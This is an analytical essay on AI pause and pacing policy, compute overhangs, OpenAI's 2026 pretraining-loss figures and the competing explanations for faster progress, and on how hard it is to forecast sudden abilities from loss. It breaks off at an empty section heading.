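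In a comment on AI Impacts' site, one reader objected that AI may differ from most technologies because its main bottleneck may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. How much cheaper it would get depends on what the pause covers. Jet engines improved without demand from makers of racing cars, who bought almost none of them, but a complete stop to AI would remove much of the demand for AI chips. If only the largest training runs were banned, companies would still need chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments. That demand would help chips keep improving, so the overhang would be larger than after a complete stop.

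Heninger's search also found that the capacity of optical cables stalled and then rapidly caught up with its old trend. Heninger excluded this case because the delay came from the technology itself, as the next generation of cable needed three changes to work together. The case still matters for staged scaling because a company would face the same kind of jump if several of its ideas had little effect until it combined them, whether or not anyone had imposed a pause.

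#### Slower learning and pauses in research

Stopping large runs would also slow the discovery of new methods. Josephson estimates that methods that need a lot of compute to show their value account for perhaps 99 percent of past efficiency gains. Researchers who can't run large experiments would find fewer such methods. Tom Davidson, lead author on the 2023 study, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that the experiments leading companies consider small may now use hundreds of powerful chips. If a pause allowed experiments of that size, research would continue, but with less evidence about what happens at full scale. The jump that builds up during the pause might then be smaller than the formula implies and harder to predict.

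A pause could also cover research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Fewer unused ideas would build up during a research pause than under a ban on large runs alone, but a research pause would be hard to enforce completely because many of the innovations on Barnett's list took little compute.

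Larsen and Dean would instead limit the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable, and have independent auditors check it. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They want governments to use that year to set up a more durable policy. In their example, a company's research into more capable models falls from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power. The company keeps its chips, so if the limit ended suddenly, it could more than triple that research by moving chips back.

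#### What safety researchers could do with the time

A pause gives safety researchers more time, but only with existing models. They could improve their tests, monitors and security, and governments could write rules for future models. OpenAI wrote in a 2023 post that its best safety work came from studying its most capable models, which suggests that time with an old model is less useful than time with a new one. Yet some of this work, such as securing a company's computers, does not need a stronger model. The value of the extra time therefore depends partly on whether the remaining problems already show up in existing models.

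#### Resuming in small steps

A company does not have to use its whole backlog in its first run after a pause. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman describes two simple models. In one, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate and the whole delay remains. Stein-Perlman expects something in between. A reply to the 2023 post *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests that a gradual, partial catch-up would delay powerful AI but shorten the most critical period.

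Without a pause, the company in the earlier example trains new models after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, each a step of 2.7×. With an 18-month pause, it could take four steps of the same size after 18, 20, 22 and 24 months and still have an equally strong model after 24 months. It would have 18 months to study its old model instead of six, but only two months with each of the first three new models before training the next.

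The company could also keep its steps six months apart after the pause, so the fourth model would arrive after 36 months. That would preserve the time for study but delay the strongest model by a year. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position, and prefers "pacing", or choosing how fast development proceeds. But at this slower pace the company would still have an unused backlog of about 7.5× after every step, and a less patient competitor with similar chips and methods could use all of it in a single run.

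## The faster progress of 2026 and its competing explanations

OpenAI may have used up a backlog of this kind in 2026. Its base models improved far faster that year than in the previous three, and one explanation is that the company had two years of unused research and a lot of unused computing power. Others credit bigger training runs, a new model design, or AI systems that help with the research, and at least one critic doubts the measurement. Which explanation is right matters to companies planning their next step, because some imply a single jump and others imply that large steps will continue.

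### The two companies' loss figures

Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses in November 2026, all measured on the same text. A loss is easier to picture as a probability. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the token that came next:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
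|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 48% |

Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models hardly improved on this measure in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Don't Worry About the Vase dates the recovery to GPT-5.3 and rates GPT-5.5 about equal to GPT-4.5. Most of the improvement in 2026 therefore came after GPT-5.5.

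Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in 2024 to 0.225 for its most capable internal model in November 2026. These losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but the two can't be compared directly because the companies tested on different text and split text into tokens differently. If two models each give a word a probability of 0.4, the loss for that word is 0.92 in both cases. A model that reads the word as one token has a loss of 0.92 per token, while a model that reads it as two tokens averages 0.46, even though both predict the word equally well. Faisal reports that Kaplan says only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

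Comparing percentage changes in loss removes the effect of a constant difference in tokens per word, but not the effect of different test text. OpenAI's loss fell by 19 percent from GPT-4o to its internal model, and Anthropic's fell by the same percentage from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its internal model. The two companies may therefore have made similar progress since 2024, with OpenAI making most of its progress in a few months.

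### METR's analysis of the break

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models and studies their risks. Two days after OpenAI published its figures, they plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

before the break: loss = L₀ + s₁ × (years until the break)

after the break: loss = L₀ − s₂ × (years since the break)

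L₀ is the loss at the break, and s₁ and s₂ are the yearly rates of improvement before and after it. The best fit puts the break in February 2026. Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would take six and a half years at the old rate and eleven months at the new one. They left the internal model out of the fit, so the result does not depend on an unreleased system.

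The factor of seven is less certain than the existence of a break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Thirteen models is a small sample for estimating two slopes and the date of a break. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the earlier slope, because that slope is close to zero. If the later slope stays at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 makes the ratio 4, and one of 0.016 makes it 10.

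A single line also hides how uneven the earlier period was. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released only months apart, and then barely moved for nearly three years. OpenAI's record looks more like two falls separated by a long flat stretch than like slow progress followed by fast progress.

According to Techkoll, METR later added that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

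### Why capability indexes show no equal break

Finished models improved only slightly faster on the Epoch Capabilities Index, much less than one would expect if base models improved seven times as fast. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex 156.2 in February 2026, a rate of about 12.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is about 17 points a year from February on, or 1.4 times the earlier rate. Even this difference could be measurement error, because Epoch's range for GPT-5.3 Codex is 153.7 to 159.7.

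*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assesses public models using METR's own index, the MCI, which has no matching break either. On 5 December, three of the same researchers proposed an explanation in a short note, which METR describes as less carefully reviewed than its research reports. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a large number of output tokens. Benchmarks usually let a model write as much as it needs, so a model that makes better use of long reasoning can score higher with the same loss.

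On this account, OpenAI's models kept improving at a fairly steady overall rate, but the source of the improvement changed. In 2024 and 2025 most of it came from longer and better reasoning, with almost no change in loss. In 2026 more of it came from better base models. Both sources depend on the same researchers and chips, so a company that moved people and computing power from reasoning training to pretraining would see roughly this pattern, with gains from base models speeding up as gains from reasoning slowed down.

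Some independent tests fit the idea. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 on its general index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On its index of coding agents, GPT-6 Astra scored only two points higher but used a third as many tokens. If a better base model reaches the same answer with less reasoning, an index that ignores the amount of reasoning will miss the improvement. (The two indexes disagree, however: Epoch AI puts GPT-6 Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol.)

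An index can also miss an improvement when its benchmarks are too easy. OpenAI reported scores of 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so these benchmarks can show almost no further progress.

A lower loss on one kind of text also does not mean that a model improves most at related tasks. OpenAI measured its models' losses on code, but Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index. On the software engineering version, it scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

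### The case for a backlog

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the most detailed explanation other than faster research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's break. According to gw, it was also common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during the previous two years.

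gw reconstructs the sequence as follows. OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research all at once, and then used its unspent computing power in a few larger runs, some of which may have overlapped. The dates allow for this. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

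OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, similarly says the model "brings together years of research and big bets", including in pretraining. Companies tend to present new products as the result of long effort, so this is weaker evidence than Brockman's more specific remark.

A backlog of ordinary size could explain the faster progress. With methods improving 3× a year and available compute growing 2.5× a year, two years of waiting builds up a step of (3 × 2.5)², or about 56×. If loss falls with the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for small Transformers, a 56-fold step lowers the reducible part of the loss by 31 percent. That would produce the fall of 0.143 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra if about half of GPT-4o's loss were reducible. Outsiders know neither the true exponent nor the reducible share, but these numbers are plausible enough that the explanation doesn't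 require a sudden acceleration in research.

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.149, or 0.04 a year. If OpenAI's research progressed steadily throughout but the company failed to put it into its models for two years, the flat years help explain the faster progress of 2026, and 0.04 a year is the better estimate of OpenAI's underlying pace. That is nearly twice METR's earlier rate and about a quarter of the later one.

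### Larger runs and a new architecture

Extra compute alone almost certainly can't explain the fall. GPT-4.5 was pretrained with about ten times the compute of its predecessor, but its loss was lower than GPT-4o's by less than 0.03. At that rate, a fall of 0.143 would take about five tenfold increases, or 100,000 times the compute. Pretraining compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year, which comes to about 40× over two and a half years. Either OpenAI's methods improved a great deal, or GPT-4.5's pretraining was unusually inefficient. The second possibility would fit gw's account of a company struggling to scale up its pretraining, and would mean that compute could have contributed more to the fall once OpenAI had solved the problem.

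Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as "lightly looped" and as OpenAI's first "Stargate" model, after the company's data-centre project. In a looped model, the same layers process each token more than once, which adds computation without adding parameters. More hardware and a new design could both have contributed to the low losses of late 2026. But GPT-6 Astra came out seven months after METR's break, so either could explain the start of the faster progress only if earlier models had it too.

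The evidence that larger training runs don't explain the faster progress is stronger for Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Faisal reports that these included models that advanced the state of the art, and that outsiders had assumed they took much more compute. Anthropic's progress must have come largely from using compute more efficiently.

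That disclosure is less reassuring about the next step. If Anthropic has enough compute for much larger runs than those that produced these models, it has a compute overhang. It could apply efficient methods already proven in its products to a much larger run without discovering anything new.

### Whether the measurement misleads

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out text.

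A small sample matters less here than in an opinion poll because every model was tested on the same text. An unusually hard passage raises all their losses together, so its effect largely cancels out when the models are compared. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to produce a fall of 0.14.

A bias towards newer models would be more serious. If OpenAI's recent training data contain more code in the style of its own codebase, newer models would predict the test text better without improving as much elsewhere. OpenAI's developers also increasingly use AI to write code, and if the test set includes such code, models trained on similar output would predict it easily. The change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens is a smaller concern, because it came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, long before the break.

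Two other observations make it unlikely that the whole fall is an illusion. Anthropic measured its models on different text and also seems to have found faster improvement in 2026. And overfeed.news reports Pachocki as saying that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Familiarity with OpenAI's code would not be enough to produce such results. Ord may still be right about part of the fall, which would lower METR's factor of seven.

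### How much AI is speeding up the research

The explanation with the most serious consequences is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed up their own development. The main evidence concerns Anthropic. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of the company's progress, based partly on non-public data. It found that Anthropic's models were gaining points on the company's internal capabilities index, the AECI, about 1.9 times as fast as the earlier trend.

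dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the newer rate as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The published scores of older models agree with this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140.5 in February 2025, which also comes to about 15 points a year.

#### What METR thinks caused it

According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), METR's best guess is that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but Anthropic had the details removed from the public version, so readers can't check one of the main alternative explanations.

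The assessment quotes eleven Anthropic researchers. According to dprkay, one of them named hiring as the main cause of the speed-up, and a second ranked it among the top two. The public version hides another researcher's preferred explanation and shows only that it was something other than AI. Hiring can explain an acceleration only if hiring itself sped up, because steady growth in research staff would already be part of the earlier trend.

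Researchers' impressions are also a poor measure of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. Six months later, METR thought that roughly this was happening.

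#### A jump or a steeper slope

METR described the change as a steeper trend. dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a smaller increase in slope fits about as well. The jump comes with Mythos, a larger family of Claude models, and the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio is 1.69 if the steeper slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which allows time for the model to affect Anthropic's research. METR argues against a jump with no change in slope, but not necessarily against a jump combined with a steeper slope.

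The distinction matters for planning because a larger model family raises scores once, giving the next model in the family a higher starting point, while a steeper slope makes every later step larger. The data are too noisy to show how much each contributed, and dprkay acknowledges that the apparent acceleration may be a result of wide error bars that happens to match what people expected.

The smaller Opus models seem to have improved even faster than the Mythos ones, at about 35 points a year. That can't continue for long, or Opus would overtake Mythos. Anthropic may have been distilling the larger models into the smaller ones, which would let them catch up quickly.

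#### Evidence from OpenAI

The share of tasks that OpenAI reports its models complete rose from 23 to 46 percent. Suppose, unrealistically, that all research consists of tasks like these, that a completed task takes no human time, and that a failed one takes as much as it would without AI. People would then do 77 percent of the work at first and 54 percent later, so research would go 1.3 times as fast as without AI at first and 1.85 times as fast later. Doubling the completion rate would therefore make research only about 1.4 times as fast as it was at the lower rate. Checking the models' work and waiting for experiments to finish would both reduce this gain.

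OpenAI's researchers were also using far more AI. dprkay reads a company graph as showing that their usage doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, when the researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of tokens a day. These figures don't measure how much more the researchers discovered.

A team at Latent Space with early access to GPT-6 Astra used more than 20 billion tokens testing it. They report that it could choose and train models, label data, keep experiments running, and direct 20 to 50 copies of itself at once. They conclude that it can automate much of OpenAI's own engineering. Automating this work on existing methods is valuable because researchers spend much of their time on it, but it is different from finding the next large gain in efficiency.

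Timing also limits how far AI assistance can explain OpenAI's break. GPT-5.3 came out in February 2026, so its pretraining finished before then. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months to appear in a model. On that estimate, researchers settled on the methods behind the start of the break sometime between August and November 2025, nearly a year before OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra. AI could have contributed more to the later, larger part of the fall.

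#### The feedback loop

Davidson breaks the process into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. A weak effect at any stage can keep progress from accelerating.

Davidson was most impressed by the first stage. As Anthropic's models improved by about two years' progress at the earlier pace, the useful research labour they supplied grew much more than he had expected. There is less evidence on the second stage. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in its training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless unless compute growth speeds up too. But progress could still hit a limit at several times the present pace, especially if researchers need ever larger runs to find gains that grow with scale.

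Progress accelerated even if AI did not cause the speed-up. In that case, unless other inputs such as staff or computing power for experiments increased a lot, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than before, which would strengthen the third stage. Davidson thinks that an eventual self-sustaining acceleration has become more likely, but that the evidence could still support either conclusion.

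### Reasoning training reaching companies at different times

nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for Anthropic's break. On Epoch's index, the industry's leading models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's rate did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

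People attributed OpenAI's acceleration to reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic's, a year later, to coding agents that help with research. nostalgebraist asks why the two need different causes. If AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of the one from reasoning training, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, the two companies each seem to have doubled their rate of improvement once, at different times.

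One objection to nostalgebraist's suggestion is that Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The suggestion can be right only if Anthropic did not use such training on a large scale until months later. That is possible, since a company can release a reasoning model long before it puts much of its compute into this kind of training. METR's redacted factor from late 2025 would fit the suggestion well if it were a change of this sort, but outsiders can't know whether it was.

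The argument also can't explain OpenAI's loss figures. Reinforcement learning hardly changes pretraining loss, so its late arrival would leave the loss curve almost unchanged. OpenAI's break in loss and Anthropic's break in capability may have different causes, even though they came within a few months of each other.

The speed-up from reasoning training may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* describes a similar change in how fast the length of tasks that models can complete is growing, from about 3× a year before 2024 to 10× a year, which is also about a doubling of speed on a logarithmic scale. It predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow so much faster than total spending.

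### What each explanation implies for the next step

| Explanation | What should happen next | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog at OpenAI | A return to slower progress once it has used the stored ideas and chips | When its researchers first tested each method |
| Larger runs | Progress limited by the supply of chips | Loss plotted against training compute |
| New architecture | One jump if the gain is fixed, larger steps if it grows with scale | Old and new designs trained at several sizes |
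| AI-assisted research | Continued fast progress, and perhaps further acceleration | How quickly comparable teams work with more and less AI |
| Reasoning training arriving late at Anthropic | Fast progress until this training takes up much of the compute | The yearly split of compute between training stages |
| Misleading measurement | No change in the true pace | Losses on several kinds of recent text, counted per character |

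Raschka has asked for the graph of loss against training compute. If OpenAI had only made its runs larger, all its models would lie on one curve. Better methods would move the newer models below that curve. But a backlog and AI-assisted research would both have that effect, so the graph could not show which was responsible.

The next few models might help decide between these explanations. A loss of 0.732 in November 2026 should fall to about 0.69 a year later if OpenAI's underlying pace is 0.04 a year, or to about 0.58 if METR's faster rate continues. The internal model is already 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, which is nine months of progress at the slower rate and about two at the faster one. That seems to favour continued fast progress, but it may also be another of the overlapping scale-ups that gw describes. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI scientist Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche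 of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

METR's idea about output tokens is easier to test. Developers could run old and new models on the same benchmarks with the same output-token limits. If OpenAI's newer models lead by a wide margin under tight limits and a much smaller one under generous limits, the break in loss was a real improvement that did not show up in the usual indexes.

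OpenAI could settle much of the argument about the backlog from its own records. For each method that made GPT-6.2 Astra more efficient, it could publish the month of the first promising trial and the size of the gain, without describing the method. If most of the gain came from ideas that researchers had tested by mid-2025, the company was catching up with its own research. If most came from ideas first tested in 2026, the research itself had become faster, and a company that based its next scaling step on the average progress of earlier years would make the step much too large.

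## Sudden abilities from gradual gains in prediction

A company that could predict its next model's pretraining loss exactly would still not know what the model could do. Loss is an average over a large body of text, while many abilities that matter for safety depend on getting every part of a long task right. A small improvement in the average can take a model from almost always failing at such a task to usually succeeding.

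### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. Breaking into a well-defended network might be like this, or writing a long proof. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of completing the task = p^50

A model that is 90 percent reliable on each step completes the task about 0.5 percent of the time. At 99 percent reliability, it succeeds about 61 percent of the time. In the table below, each row halves the error rate of the row above:

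| Errors per step | Success on a single step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 7.7% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 99.375% | 73% |

Someone who looked only at the middle column would see slow progress near the top of the scale.

On real tasks, however, a model can notice a mistake and go back. If a model with 90 percent reliability learns to catch and repair nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99 percent and it completes the task 61 percent of the time, though it makes as many mistakes as before. Learning to check its work can therefore be enough to produce a jump. But tasks vary in difficulty, so a model's average score over many tasks usually rises more gradually than its score on any one of them.

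A low success rate may be enough if a program can recognise a correct result, as it can with formal proofs. If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one success, and a thousand have a 99 percent chance. An intruder who sets off an alarm on the first failed attempt can't keep trying, so a model may become useful for proofs well before it becomes useful for break-ins of similar length.

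All of this can happen with little change in the average loss. Most of a model's uncertainty about the next token is harmless, because a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways. If one token in a thousand decides whether a step succeeds, and the model's probability for the right one rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the loss on that token falls from 0.105 to 0.010. But this lowers the average over all tokens by only about 0.0001. OpenAI publishes its losses to three decimal places, so its graph would not show the change. A model could also lower its loss noticeably by learning how a company's programmers lay out their code, while gaining very little ability.

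### The abilities OpenAI saw at each level of loss

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, according to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up if AI research advanced just as suddenly, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on his post.

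OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of these results were complete solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. The results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing time.

OpenAI's graph also has labels for the abilities that the company associates with particular models. A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), lists them. GPT-4.5 had no label, but is included here for comparison:

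| Pretraining loss | Model | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.986 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.913 | GPT-4 | Better answers when it thinks first |
| 0.876 | GPT-4.5 | No label |
| 0.871 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | Useful programming |
| 0.828 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Expert cybersecurity |
| 0.761 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solving a Millennium Prize problem |
| 0.68–0.70 | None yet | Further transformative abilities, not specified |

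(The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's graph does not name the one it means, but the company had announced in September that about 10,000 copies of an internal model had solved a version of the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids.)

This is an insider's account of one company's models, written after the event. Its most convincing part is the mathematics, because OpenAI was already running the test, so the results didn't appear just because someone tried it for the first time. But Pachocki gives no success rates for the earlier models, so outsiders can't tell how abrupt the change was.

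The levels are also approximate. Pachocki's text places the great advances in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, while the graph puts expert cybersecurity at 0.828. The graph also doesn't support the simple relationship described in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), in which each drop in loss brought new skills. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex had almost the same loss, but the graph labels only the later model as useful for programming. A year of better reinforcement learning and tools probably made much of the difference. The model that began solving open problems presumably benefited from such improvements too, so a loss of 0.76 might not have been enough without them.

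Even steady progress will also look sudden when models are tested on unsolved problems. Mathematicians have already solved the easier ones, so a model slightly less able than the best mathematicians will solve almost none of the rest, while a slightly better one can start on problems that have accumulated over decades. A model that could solve one in a thousand of OpenAI's 4,000 problems would produce four results. OpenAI got 372 with a model that still failed on 91 percent of them. Progress in finding security flaws in heavily inspected software may also look sudden, because people have already found and fixed the easier ones.

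### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden abilities well before OpenAI published its losses. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) traces the term "emergent abilities" to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who used it for abilities that appear to be absent in smaller models and abruptly present in larger ones. Many readers took the paper as evidence that nobody could forecast such abilities.

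In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues attributed many of the sharp transitions to the way researchers scored the tests. For example, if a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit sum rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the share of answers with all five digits right rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. The ability seems to appear suddenly when researchers give credit only for perfect answers, but they see steady improvement when they count correct digits.

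A smoother score makes an ability easier to forecast, but the ability still arrives just as suddenly for the people it affects. A network's owner cares whether an intruder gets in, and a model that completes 45 of the 50 steps needed to break in has not got in. The all-or-nothing score is therefore the right one for this kind of harm, but a developer who wants a warning should also measure the separate steps.

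*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) later noted that some jumps remain "stubbornly emergent" whichever measure researchers choose. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites tasks on which models get worse as they grow, and others on which they get worse and then better. On a task of the second kind, a developer who extrapolated from small models would predict a decline just before the ability improved.

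Another group of researchers argued in 2024 that abilities appear at a particular loss rather than at a particular model size. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) shows this in a small, artificial setting, where models of several sizes learned to predict sequences that break off and later resume. Larger models learned from fewer examples, but models of every size became able to predict the start of a resumed sequence at a loss of about 0.065. Predicting the next element is a closely related skill, but it appeared earlier, at a quite different loss of just over 0.10. These losses are not on the same scale as OpenAI's. They were consistent across model sizes, but the researchers found them by training models and measuring.

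### What developers can forecast

Loss follows a power law, so developers can forecast it fairly well when their methods stay the same. They can also use a model's loss on one collection of text to predict its loss on another. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes work that extrapolated this relationship to about 20 times the training compute. That range is ample for a planned doubling, but a jump of the size that an 18-month backlog could produce would be about the limit.

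Average benchmark scores are the next easiest to predict. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Plotted against loss, the models' average accuracy on five language benchmarks fell on a single curve. Small models score close to zero on harder tests of mathematics and programming, so the researchers instead measured the probability that the models gave to a correct answer on those tests. This probability can rise long before a model produces the answer by itself, so it is a promising early warning for abilities that a company already knows how to test.

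*Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding that the relationship between loss and ability holds across changes in model size, architecture and even how text is split into tokens, provided the pretraining data stay the same. But Patel and Han found that better data may be one of the main sources of efficiency gains. A company that makes a large jump by changing its data therefore has the least reason to trust the curve relating loss to ability in its earlier models.

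*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that models with the same loss could score differently on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), researchers varied a pretraining setting that keeps a model's parameters small, then trained each model further on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss usually did better after this further training, but the setting with the lowest loss did not always produce the best final model.

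Individual tasks are much harder to forecast than averages. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues that found as few as 39 percent of tasks improved reliably with scale. An average can still be predictable because surprises on different tasks partly cancel out. For safety, however, a shortfall on one task doesn't offset a dangerous gain on another. A model that is worse than expected at trivia and better than expected at designing a pathogen may have exactly the average score its developer predicted.

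### Did anyone predict which abilities would appear where?

Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. His remark partly reflects secrecy, because outsiders could not have made such a prediction in OpenAI's units before the company published its losses. OpenAI's researchers could have made one, but the company has not published any.

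In *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, an online discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one participant imagines asking a researcher whether anyone wrote down predictions beforehand and being told that nobody did. The participant adds that a straight line on a graph of loss is of little use unless one knows the loss at which a model can, for example, reorganise a large program unaided.

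A dated forecast is the nearest thing to a test. In November 2025, OpenAI predicted in *AI progress and recommendations* that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Less than a year later, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result and then the 372 others. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The forecast got the order right but was about two years too late, even though OpenAI had access to all of its own unpublished data.

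That error doesn't prove Yudkowsky's point, because OpenAI's forecast was tied to a date. OpenAI may have misjudged how soon its models would reach a given loss, rather than which abilities that loss would bring. That mistake would have been easy to make. GPT-5.2 had a loss of 0.888 in December 2025, and at the pace of the previous three years, OpenAI would not have reached 0.76 until late 2031. Someone who knew exactly what would happen at 0.76, but trusted that trend, would have made a larger error than OpenAI did.

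Forecasting a capabilities index would not have helped much either. The leading models' scores on Epoch's index rose only somewhat faster in 2026 than before, so a simple extrapolation would have been fairly close, but it would not have indicated that hundreds of open problems were about to be solved.

OpenAI's announcement surprised the mathematicians who wrote in to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) over the following days. Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a technique from his own work in the solutions to two very different problems. These mathematicians chose to write in, and there is no record of what they expected beforehand, but they are the people best placed to judge how hard the problems were.

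Yudkowsky's remark therefore holds up in a narrower form. Researchers have predicted losses, average scores and the general direction of progress, and some of these predictions were good. But nobody seems to have published a forecast of both a major ability and the loss at which it would appear. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68–0.70 specifies the loss but not the ability, which makes it hard to prove wrong.

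A company could keep a better record of its forecasts with little effort. Before each large training run, its researchers could write down the success rate they expect on each dangerous task they test, with a range, and later compare it with the result. After several models, the company would know how often its forecasts fail and by how much, and could set its safety margin accordingly.

### Why equal steps can carry unequal danger

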